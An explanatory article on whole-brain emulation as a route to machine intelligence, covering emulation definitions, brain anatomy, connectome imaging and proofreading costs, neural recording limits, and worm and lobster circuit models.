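# Whole-brain emulation as a route to machine intelligence, and the roles of neocortex and subcortical tissue

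## What whole-brain emulation is and what a brain consists of

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into a computer. The standard description is in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which grew out of a 2007 workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers would scan a particular brain's structure in detail and use the scan to build a software model faithful enough to behave in essentially the same way as the original. Science-fiction writers call this uploading. Emulation of human brains remains hypothetical, though partial models of worm and fly brains already run on ordinary computers. Emulation is relevant to artificial intelligence because human brains are intelligent, so a working copy of one would be an intelligent machine.

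### Neurons, spikes, synapses and plasticity

The brain works mainly through cells called neurons. A neuron has branching dendrites that receive signals, a cell body, and an axon, the fibre that carries signals to other cells. *Brain Basics*, a primer from the US neurology institute NINDS, notes that some axons are shorter than the width of a hair, while others run from the brain down the spinal cord.

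The signal that travels along an axon is a spike, or action potential. At rest, the inside of a neuron is about 60 millivolts below the outside. Incoming signals push that voltage up or down. If it reaches a threshold, channels in the cell membrane open, sodium ions rush in, and the voltage rises to about +40 millivolts before falling back, according to the medical reference work StatPearls. A spike lasts around a millisecond and is all-or-nothing. Byrne, in *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, compares it to lighting a fuse, where a hotter match does not make the fuse burn brighter. A stronger stimulus produces more spikes per second but not larger ones, so many computer models ignore the shape of a spike and keep only its timing.

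A synapse is where a neuron passes a signal to another cell. The arriving spike releases small packets of a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses the gap and attaches to receptors on the other side. Excitatory neurotransmitters make the receiving neuron more active, and inhibitory ones make it less active. StatPearls gives an average of roughly 1,000 synapses per neuron. The true figure may be higher. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes a model with 600 per neuron as having five to ten times too few, which implies 3,000 to 6,000. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine or oxytocin, are chemical signals that change how neurons behave over seconds to hours.

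Plasticity is the capacity of synapses to grow stronger or weaker with use. OpenStax's *Synaptic mechanisms of long term memory* describes the long-term kind, which lasts hours, days or weeks, as the best-supported mechanism for learning and memory, although the link is still debated. If that account is right, a person's memories and skills are stored largely in the strengths of their synapses. A copy would then need those strengths as well as the wiring, and the rules for changing them if it were to learn anything new.

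### The main parts of the brain

- The neocortex is a six-layered sheet a few millimetres thick, found only in mammals. It supports perception, language, planning and voluntary movement.
- The hippocampus helps to form and retrieve some kinds of memory. It is also where neuroscientists have studied long-term strengthening of synapses most thoroughly, as Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001), in *Long-Term Synaptic Potentiation*, note.
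- The striatum belongs to the basal ganglia, clusters of neurons deep in the brain that help to start and combine movements. Parkinson's disease affects this system.
- The thalamus sends information from the body on to the cortex, and also takes messages from the cortex and distributes them elsewhere. Ask Biologist's *What's Your Brain* likens it to a switching station.
- The hypothalamus, about the size of a pearl, helps to control waking, stress responses and emotion.
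- The brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. Its lowest part, the medulla, controls breathing, heartbeat and swallowing, according to AboutKidsHealth's *An overview of the brain*.
- The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, coordinates movement and takes part in learning new movements.

The cerebral cortex consists of the neocortex and some older tissue, including the hippocampus. (Textbooks vary on the hippocampus; CUNY's *The Brain and Nervous System* lists it among the subcortical structures.) Subcortical tissue means the striatum, the adjacent pallidum, the thalamus, the hypothalamus and the brainstem. Non-cortical tissue means all of these plus the cerebellum. The one-line descriptions above of what each part does are simplified, and researchers disagree about how much the non-cortical parts contribute to intelligence.

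### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces what its processor and memory did, step by step, without modelling the electric currents inside the chips. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains, distinguishing emulation, which mimics the internal causes of outward results, from simulation, which mimics the results themselves.

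They also give a stricter version. Suppose a system has a state x(t), which changes under a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which produces outputs O(t) through a function g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system has its own state X, rule F and output function G. It simulates the original if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. The simulation is also an emulation if F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A computer emulating a brain can therefore store a neuron's voltage as a number in memory, but it can't follow a different rule and use G to correct the outputs.

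Requiring an emulation to match the original exactly would rule out brains, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny initial differences grow until the copy and the original behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom reply that real brains already function despite considerable noise. If the copy's errors are smaller than that noise, it will behave in a way the original might well have. An emulated person would have to act in character, but nobody could use the copy to predict everything the original would do.

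Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) keep the distinction in their survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, and add that an emulation matches the original's internal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Whether a model counts as an emulation therefore depends on the level chosen. A model could be an emulation at the level of spiking neurons while leaving out most of the underlying chemistry.

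Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model could pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. A diary contains too little information to specify its writer's brain. This thought experiment shows why matching someone's behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence of having copied them.

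Even specialists still use the term "brain simulator" loosely. Schons, who led the survey, told the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* that large language models are brain simulators "in a sense". In *Building Brains on a Computer*, he writes that they are not, because their architecture differs from the brain's. Under the survey's definition, a language model counts as a simulation of whatever human behaviour it matches, regardless of its architecture.

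### How much detail a copy needs

No practical copy could track every molecule, so emulation depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the existence of a level of detail below which events stop mattering individually. Computers have such a level. A chip's logic operations do not depend on the fluctuations in its currents, so an emulator can work with bits alone. Turbulent fluids have no such level, and predicting the large swirls requires simulating the small ones too. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if brains turned out to resemble turbulence in this respect. They also cite a finding that stimulating individual neurons can influence an animal's sensory decisions, which is a reason to model single neurons but little evidence about whether single molecules need to be modeled.

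The roadmap has a scale of eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most attendees settled on levels 4 to 6. Level 4 is a network of spiking neurons. Level 5 adds ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell, and level 6 adds concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules. Two attendees thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that parts of the first emulations would need protein-level detail, at levels 8 or 9. An informal poll of a small group of invited experts is weak evidence, and the question hasn't been settled since. Zanichelli and colleagues treat it as one that only experiments can answer.

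The right level also depends on the purpose. Sandberg and Bostrom rank possible achievements in a ladder:

| Rung | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | An inventory of the brain's parts and a complete scan, combined into a database |
| 3 | A running model with basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states |
| 4 | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | The memories and skills of one particular individual |
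| 6 | Filling a human social role, having conscious experience, or being the same person as the original |

Someone who wants to upload themselves needs at least rung 5, and presumably the parts of rung 6 that concern consciousness and identity. Rung 4 would be enough for machine intelligence, because a generic human mind that could learn would be useful even without a particular person's memories.

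### The minimum for calling a model an emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom's ladder describes what a copy should be able to do. The 2025 survey adds a test of what it should contain. In the final edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, set five conditions for a "minimal brain emulation":

- It covers approximately all the neurons.
- An accurate connectome, meaning a map of the neurons and the synapses between them, constrains its wiring.
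- It includes a diversity of cell types.
- Its neurons are at least point neurons, which treat each cell as a single point with no shape. A common example is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which sums its inputs, loses charge over time and fires at a threshold.
- It runs on the timescale of spikes.

This is deliberately a fairly low bar. A model that meets it is a candidate, and how accurately it matches the real brain is measured separately. The list omits plasticity and neuromodulators, so a model could qualify without being able to learn, which would leave it well short of rung 4. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons sets a tougher standard for what he calls biologically faithful emulation. It requires neurons modelled in several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neuronal cells and a virtual body. His standard is more relevant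 to machine intelligence, although it remains unknown whether every item on it is necessary.

In the preprint, Zanichelli and colleagues defined a "whole brain" model as one that includes at least 90% of the neurons in the biological brain. They later raised the threshold to 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. The project's own page, MxSchons' *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, dates the preprint to October 2025 and the final edition to January 2026.

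Both thresholds give odd results for a human brain. A perfect copy of the neocortex alone would fail badly, because the cerebellum holds most of the brain's neurons. A copy with no hypothalamus could pass, because the hypothalamus is only the size of a pearl and makes up a tiny share of the brain on either measure. The thresholds are useful for comparing projects, but not for determining which tissue a mind depends on.

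### Recording, mapping and running

Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work of emulation into three stages.

The first is to record activity in a living brain, using electrodes or microscopes that detect when neurons are active. Researchers can also switch chosen neurons on or off and watch how the rest respond, which helps separate cause from correlation.

The next step is to map the brain's structure, which with present methods requires a dead brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice. Software then traces the neurons from one slice to the next, and people correct its errors.

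The last stage is to run the model with a simulated or robotic body. Signals from the body's senses drive the model, the model's outputs move the body, and researchers compare the resulting behaviour with the animal's. If the two differ, the data are incomplete or the equations are wrong.

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom divided the task differently, into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and simulating the model. They hoped that researchers might be able to infer from images alone what each neuron and synapse does, but listed this among the main uncertainties. The 2025 survey makes recording a separate stage because a wiring map leaves many properties of neurons and synapses undetermined. Recordings help determine those properties, and researchers can test the finished model against recordings they didn't use to fit it.

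### Three routes to machine intelligence

Whole-brain emulation proper would copy a brain without understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a builder needs only a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Intelligence should then emerge in the copy as it does in the original, whether or not anyone can explain how. However, they add that builders would need some theory to know which data to collect, and enough understanding of the brain's higher functions to test the result.

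A second possibility is to work out the brain's algorithms and rebuild them in ordinary software. Once engineers understand an algorithm, they can discard the biological detail. An emulation project could contribute to AI in this way even if it fell well short of a full copy. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the survey, presents brain models partly as a way to "reverse-engineer evolution's solutions to hard computational problems".

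Developers can also build AI without brain data, as they did with today's large language models. Such a model starts with random numerical settings, predicts the next piece of text, and adjusts the settings whenever the prediction is wrong. Schons compares the result to an aeroplane, which flies without a bird's feathers or muscles. He also thinks language models already surpass humans in many cognitive tasks, so anyone who proposes copying a brain to reach machine intelligence has to explain what the copy would add.

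It remains to establish whether emulation is feasible and whether it would be useful once other kinds of AI exist. Both depend on how much the copy must include. Zanichelli and colleagues leave open whether it needs the entire body and nervous system, the brain alone, or only a region such as the cortex or the cerebellum. Copying only the neocortex would be a considerably smaller project, but if the neocortex does little without the tissue beneath it, the copy would have to include the whole brain.

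## Mapping a brain's wiring

Mapping a connectome requires images fine enough to follow each neuron along its whole length, so the resolution needed depends on the smallest structures. A synapse is 200 to 800 nanometres across, but the gap inside it is only 20 to 30 nanometres, and the thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers usually aim for voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres on a side. At 10 nanometres, one cubic millimetre of tissue contains a million billion voxels.

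### From a brain to a stack of images

The work starts with chemical fixation. As they kill the animal, technicians flush its brain with chemicals that preserve the tissue's structure. They then remove the brain and stain it with a heavy metal, usually osmium, so that cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. In a large block, the stain may not reach the middle. Laboratories get reliable results with pieces about a millimetre thick. A mouse brain is around half a cubic centimetre, and *The Mind of a Mouse* (Abbott, Bock and colleagues, 2020) lists uniform staining at that scale among the hurdles to a whole-mouse map.

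Some laboratories next cut the whole sample into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick and image them one at a time. Others leave the block inside the microscope, image its exposed face, remove a thin layer and image the new face. They remove the layer with a knife or with an ion beam, which can take off as little as 5 nanometres and so gives much finer detail in depth. The ion beam destroys what it removes, so laboratories cannot re-image a bad layer as they could a section collected on a silicon wafer.

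Losing even a few sections damages the map, because each neuron passes through so many. At 20 nanometres per section, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 of them. If several in a row are missing or torn, the axon disappears on one side of the gap and reappears on the other among many similar-looking ones. Such defects are a primary cause of the errors that people later have to fix by hand. Technicians must also cut large brains into slabs before sectioning them, and smooth slabs get harder to cut as the brain gets bigger.

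Electron microscopes can resolve much finer detail than a wiring map requires, so the problem with imaging is speed. The fastest machines split their beam into 91 beams that scan small patches in parallel. Allowing for downtime and sample changes, Zanichelli and colleagues put their real output at 100 to 200 million voxels per second. At the higher rate, twenty of these machines running continuously would need about four years to image a mouse brain. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024), a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so the same twenty machines would need nearly 10,000 years. Imaging a human brain in four years would take 48,000 machines. Advanced instruments cost between $0.5 million and $10 million each, so the microscopes alone would cost at least $24 billion.

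### From images to neurons

Software first has to align the images. If two neighbouring images are misaligned, an axon in one may seem to stop, or to continue into a different cell in the next. Misalignment is one of the main causes of tracing errors. The best recent methods have cut it to 0.06% of image pairs, but an axon that crosses 50,000 images could still cross up to about 30 misaligned pairs.

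Neural networks then trace the neurons by identifying which voxels belong to the same cell. Before these networks existed, people traced neurons by hand, which took about 11 hours per neuron on average in early dense reconstructions. At that rate, tracing the fruit fly brain's 140,000 neurons would have taken nearly 800 working years. Sebastian Seung, a co-leader of the fly project, said in UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain* that the full diagram would have been impossible to reconstruct manually.

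The software makes two kinds of mistake: split errors, which break one neuron into several pieces and lose connections from the map, and merge errors, which join different neurons and add connections that don't exist. Human proofreaders check the images and correct both, which is by far the most expensive part of the process. Schons puts the time needed at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The mouse figure is for a hard case, the local part of a pyramidal cell's axon. Pyramidal cells are large, branching neurons of the cortex, and simpler neurons may take much less time. *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 plan for mapping a whole mouse brain from the British medical foundation Wellcome, estimates that proofreading the map would take around 100,000 person-years with the technology of the time. That averages only about three hours for each of the brain's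 70 million neurons.

Much of the recent progress has been in automating this step:

- Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Autoproof*, trained a model on corrections that people had already made to a fly connectome. They found it could deliver 90% of the value of a guided proofreading workflow at a fifth of the cost. It also attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons automatically, which would have taken a person four years. However, this raised the completeness of the connectome's connections by only 1.3 percentage points.
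- *Probe-EM* (2026) presents a tracing method that needs no training and reduces manual proofreading time by 33.4%.
- Google's PATHFINDER, from 2025, proposes many ways of assembling fragments into neurons, then uses a second network to score whether each result has a plausible shape. It increased proofreading throughput 84-fold on high-quality images from one type of electron microscope. Other datasets may give smaller gains.

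Schons puts PATHFINDER's pace at about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years. That is a small fraction of what Wellcome expected in 2023.

### Expansion microscopy and protein barcodes

Ordinary light microscopes cannot distinguish objects closer together than about 250 nanometres, which is too coarse for tracing thin axons. Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. Technicians embed a thin piece of brain in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, loosen the tissue's proteins, and add water. The gel swells and pulls the tissue apart almost evenly. Repeating this with further gels can enlarge a sample about 24-fold, enough for an ordinary light microscope to show features as small as 15 nanometres.

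LICONN, a method published in 2025, expands brain tissue so that a light microscope can resolve it well enough to trace neurons. In samples of mouse cortex and hippocampus, it resolved about 20 nanometres sideways and 50 in depth, and tracing with the usual software and proofreading was about as accurate as with electron microscopy. But imaging a thousandth of a cubic millimetre took 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope would need roughly 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with about 80 for one 91-beam electron microscope. The light microscope is far cheaper, so a project could buy many more of them, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect that faster optics could close the gap. Distortion may be a harder problem, because large pieces of tissue don't expand evenly.

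Expansion microscopy also allows particular proteins to be tagged with fluorescent labels. Electron microscopes produce greyscale images that show a cell's shape but little of its chemistry. LICONN's developers used fluorescent labels to tell excitatory from inhibitory synapses and to find gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells that are hard to see with electron microscopy alone.

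Protein barcoding instead uses labels to reduce proofreading. PRISM, a version from the nonprofit research organisation E11 Bio, makes each neuron produce its own random combination of 18 protein tags (Payne, 2024, *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*). Repeated rounds of staining reveal which tags are present. Each tag is either there or not, so there are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible barcodes. The barcodes allow what Payne calls self-proofreading, because two fragments with the same barcode probably belong to the same neuron, even if the slice between them is missing.

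A mouse has 70 million neurons, so about 270 neurons would share each barcode, but software mostly needs to tell apart neurons that are close together. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that with 25 tags, about 10 million neurons in a human brain, or around one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. That compares well with the error rates of current tracing.

Getting the tags into the cells is much harder. Viruses usually deliver the genes for the tag proteins, and a virus injected into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. The tags must also spread along each axon to its far end, or the distant synapses will have no readable barcode. And only living neurons can make the tag proteins, so researchers couldn't barcode a donated human brain after death. Barcoding is therefore more promising for mice than for people.

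PRISM's pilot study covered part of a mouse hippocampus. In December 2024, Payne of E11 Bio predicted that PRISM, the company's own method, could produce a whole mouse connectome within five years, at a hundredth of the projected cost. Zanichelli and colleagues describe PRISM as unproven at scale.

X-ray microscopes can image several cubic millimetres of tissue without slicing it, and one group has used X-rays to resolve individual synapses. But the work requires time at a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator with a long queue of users, and is still too slow for whole brains.

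### Finished and unfinished maps

Researchers have completed maps only for worms and flies. The table shows the largest sample imaged at synaptic resolution for each animal. Most of the figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Sample | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | Whole nervous system | 302 | Complete |
| Adult fruit fly | Brain and nerve cord | 166,700 | Complete |
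| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain | At least 70,000 | Under way |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, about a millionth of the brain | About 16,000 | 104 neurons |

The biologists Sydney Brenner and John White, with colleagues in Cambridge, published the worm map in 1986. They traced every neuron by hand and combined images from several worms. The work took more than ten years, according to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*. Researchers now have about ten worm connectomes, from both sexes and several stages of development, so they can begin to see how wiring varies between individuals.

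A complete connectome of the fruit fly larva appeared in 2023, and the FlyWire map of an adult female fly's brain followed in 2024. FlyWire was made from 21 million electron microscope images from Davi Bock's laboratory, and researchers have since used it to build models of the fly brain. The Transmitter interviewed Bock for *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026).

The newest map, published in *Cell* in September 2026, covers an adult male fly. UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports 166,700 neurons and 124 million synaptic connections. The team cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and imaged them for a year with seven electron microscopes. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes the map as fully proofread. It's the first to include an intact brain and nerve cord from the same adult fly, so researchers can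 follow a circuit from the eyes to the legs. They can also compare the sexes. About 95% of brain cells are common to both, and the rest may help explain behaviours such as courtship and egg laying.

The larval zebrafish is likely to be the next animal to have its brain's wiring mapped, and would be the first vertebrate. Scientists from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one fish while it performed tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Schons expected the connectome in 2026. In September, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* still described the fish work as ongoing, and called the male fly map the largest brain map to date.

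Mapping is much further behind in mammals. The mouse sample comes from the MICrONS project, which also combined recording with mapping. According to the New York Times (2025), the researchers showed a mouse videos, recorded its visual cortex, then hardened a cubic millimetre of it and cut that into 28,000 slices. Software detected 523 million synapses, but people have fully proofread fewer than 2% of the neurons. *ConnectomeBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can proofread, reports about 200,000 proofread neurons in the same sample, but that appears to be the total number of cells, including non-neurons.

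Both mammalian samples come from the neocortex, and they are so small that many axons leave the block before reaching their targets. The samples can show how neurons in one patch of cortex connect to each other, but not how that patch connects to the thalamus or the striatum. Only a much larger map could show those links, which matter for deciding whether the neocortex could work on its own.

Larger mouse maps are in progress. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Wellcome's 2024 grant *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* supports a group in Cambridge that hopes to map complete vertebrate and mammalian brains. Bock, however, told The Transmitter that he would rather build a service for smaller, comparative projects than take on another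 enormous connectome.

### How much data a map produces

A mouse brain imaged at 10 nanometres comes to about 500 million billion voxels. At two bytes per voxel this is 1 exabyte, or a million terabytes, the same figure that Abbott, Bock and colleagues gave in 2020. Wellcome estimated half that, 500 petabytes. For a human brain, Zanichelli and colleagues calculate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousand exabytes). They cite an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the world's digital storage in 2025, so the raw images of one human brain would have filled at least an eighth of it.

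Current methods can compress the images up to 128-fold without harming the later tracing, which would reduce the data for a mouse brain to about 8 petabytes and for a human brain to between 16 and 22 exabytes. A project would need to compress the images as they came off the microscopes, because storing the raw data for one mouse in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, according to Payne. Moving the data looks feasible because imaging a human brain in a year would produce about 600 terabits per second, and detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider already produce several thousand terabits per second before filtering.

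### What a map costs

The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish has brought the figure down to about $100, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. Multiplying by the number of neurons gives a rough price for larger brains:

| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million) | Human (86 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $16,500, first worm map | $1.2 trillion | $1,400 trillion |
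| $1,000, proofreading alone for a rodent neuron | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100, recent zebrafish work | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.12 | $8 million | $10 billion |

For a human map to cost $10 billion, the price would have to fall to about 12 cents per neuron, some 860 times below the zebrafish figure. The price took about four decades to fall 165-fold, from $16,500 to $100. If it kept halving at that average rate, roughly every five years, it would reach 12 cents in another 50 years. This extrapolation is crude. The $100 figure applies to small neurons that are fairly easy to trace, so human neurons would start from a higher price. But PATHFINDER alone improved the most expensive step 84-fold, which suggests that prices could now fall much faster.

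Wellcome's 2023 estimate provides a check on the mouse figure. According to Schons's report of it, imaging would cost $200 to $300 million, with 20 microscopes running for about five years, and proofreading would cost another $7 to $21 billion. The whole project could take up to 17 years. Payne's breakdown adds $800 million for alignment and tracing, which brings the total to about $8 to $22 billion, or $115 to $315 per neuron. The simple estimate of $7 billion is just below that range.

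The estimated cost of proofreading depends heavily on wages. At the $10 an hour that Zanichelli and colleagues assume for outsourced work, 100,000 person-years would cost about $2 billion, well under Wellcome's lowest figure.

Schons now thinks a mouse map could cost about $100 million and take five years, though later in the same essay he puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. Both figures assume that software will do nearly all the proofreading. He extrapolates to about $100 billion for a first human map, or just over a dollar per neuron. Even PATHFINDER is currently too slow to meet that estimate. At its present pace of 67,200 cubic microns per hour and $10 an hour, proofreading alone would cost about $180 billion for a human brain.

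Mapping only the neocortex would save less work than one might expect from the neuron counts. The cerebellum has many neurons but makes up only about a tenth of the brain's mass, so skipping it would save little imaging. The neocortex also contains many of the large pyramidal cells that take proofreaders the longest.

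## Working out what neurons do from how they are wired

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but a working model also needs to know what each connection does. If neuron A has ten synapses onto neuron B, a spike in A might excite B, inhibit it or have no noticeable effect, and electron microscope images often can't settle which. The images leave out much of what a model needs:

- Whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and how strongly. The size of a synapse is a rough guide to its strength, and its neurotransmitter often reveals the sign. But many mammalian neurons release both excitatory and inhibitory neurotransmitters, as Randi, Sharma and colleagues note in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023).
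- The ion channels in each neuron, which determine how it responds to its inputs.
- Signals that travel outside synapses. Neuromodulators and neuropeptides (small protein-like signalling molecules) can drift through the fluid between cells and act on any neuron with the right receptor. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 receptors for them.
- The rules of plasticity. A connectome shows the synapses at the moment of death, but not how further experience would have changed them.
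- The activity of glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Zanichelli and colleagues describe their importance for emulation as poorly understood.

Protein labels could fill some of these gaps by showing which receptors and channels sit at a synapse. Researchers would still need recordings from living cells to learn how a neuron with those proteins behaves.

### Recording a living brain

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once while telling individual neurons apart. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the closest attempts covered about half of the worm's neurons and about 80% of the larval zebrafish's brain. In mice, researchers have recorded about a million cortical neurons, less than 2% of the brain's total. Human recordings at this resolution come only from clinical settings and cover very small volumes.

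Most large recordings of neural activity use calcium imaging. Researchers alter an animal's genes so that its neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does when the neuron is active. The microscope usually images each neuron 1 to 30 times a second. Some zebrafish motor neurons fire 40 to 50 spikes a second during a burst, so the images can show that a neuron was active but not when each spike occurred. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but they typically record only hundreds to a few thousand neurons. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond directly to voltage, has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in larval zebrafish at close to the speed of spikes, though only for short periods.

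The recordings are also brief. In one of the larger worm datasets, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each, out of a lifespan of about two weeks. They followed about 150 neurons in the head at 1.7 images a second. Chemical signals are even harder to follow, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of neuromodulators in these animals.

Recording capacity, measured as the number of neurons multiplied by the sampling rate, has grown about 100-fold since 2008, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue, but they have to record all the neurons at the same time, while keeping the animal alive. Anyone who maps a mouse or human brain will therefore have to infer how most of its neurons behave.

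Researchers often use optogenetics to separate cause from correlation. They give neurons a light-sensitive protein, activate one neuron with a beam of light, and see which others respond.

### The worm as a test

The worm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate. It has only 302 neurons, its wiring is fully mapped, and a home computer can run the models. Few of its neurons are thought to spike, so slow imaging misses less of their activity than it would in a mouse. But no model reproduces all of the worm's behaviour, which includes searching for food, following chemical and temperature gradients, learning which smells go with food, and sleeping.

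OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, models the worm from its ion channels up to its moving body. Researchers have made electrical measurements of only a few of those channels, so the modellers borrowed values from similar channels in other species. The simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the worm can't react to its surroundings.

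BAAIWorm, introduced in 2024, adds that feedback. It has 136 model neurons and 96 muscles, and it follows a chemical gradient in a realistic zigzag. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and assigned properties to the others according to their function. They didn't require each synapse's sign to match its neurotransmitter. An optimisation procedure chose synaptic properties that reproduced recorded activity. BAAIWorm is therefore good evidence that a network with roughly this wiring can produce the behaviour, but weak evidence that real worms produce it the same way. It also has fewer than half of the worm's neurons, well short of the survey's minimum for an emulation. According to the survey, no simulation of the worm yet accounts for neuropeptides.

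Randi and colleagues measured how much wiring alone can explain about what neurons do. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to light and glow when active, held 113 of them still, and switched on one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Their atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, or two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, activating one neuron affected the other reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The effect could pass through other cells, so these pairs need not be directly connected.

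Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to influence each other than neurons several connections apart. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

Synapse counts describe only direct links, so Randi and colleagues made a fairer comparison using a model that lets signals spread along every path in the connectome. They estimated the signs of the connections from gene expression and simulated the same experiment. The model's predictions were worse than assuming the same average response for every pair (R² was below zero, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They then fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, allowing only connections in the wiring diagram. The fit improved but was still poor, so unknown strengths and signs were evidently only part of the problem.

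Signalling outside synapses accounts for some of the rest. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack a protein involved in releasing neuropeptides and some other chemicals. Responses in the mutants agreed better with anatomy, though still not well. They also found 53 pairs of neurons that were functionally connected in ordinary worms but not in the mutants. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet three types of neuron responded strongly when the researchers activated it, although the anatomical model predicted that they would not. In the mutants those responses shrank or disappeared.

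The comparison has weaknesses. The engineered worms crawl at less than a seventh of normal speed, so signals may not spread through them normally. The anatomical model relies on assumed timings and equations that could be wrong. As many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age, and the connectomes came from different worms than the recordings did. But the RID result doesn't depend on the model, and differences in wiring can't easily explain it, because the shortest routes from RID to those neurons depend on tiny synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes.

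Modellers have since started to check their work against the atlas. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) covers a core set of neurons that control forward and backward crawling. The modellers stimulated each simulated neuron in turn to produce a map for comparison with the measured one. This is a stricter test than matching ordinary activity, because a model could produce the right activity through the wrong mechanisms.

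### Different circuits with the same rhythm

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) showed that neural circuits can produce similar activity even when the strengths of their connections and the properties of their cells differ. They studied the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Some of these neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of cells fire bursts in a fixed order. Neuroscientists already knew the circuit's wiring.

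The team reduced the circuit to three model neurons with seven synapses. Four of the synapses could take any of five strengths, and the other three could take any of six. There were also five versions of two of the neurons and six versions of the third, each with a different mix of ion channels. Every combination gave

5⁴ × 6³ × 5 × 5 × 6 = 20,250,000 circuits.

About 20% of these circuits produced bursts in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared 15 features of each rhythm, such as the length of each burst, with recordings from 99 lobsters. All 15 fell within the lobsters' range in 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. These circuits included every possible combination of neurons and, for all but one of the synapses, the full range of strengths tested.

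So a modeller with the wiring diagram and a perfect recording of the rhythm still can't tell which of these circuits the lobster has. Measuring the synapses wouldn't be enough either, because circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when the neurons themselves differed. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*. In 100 versions of a related model, the rhythm withstood changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons' own ion channels, which a connectome doesn't show.

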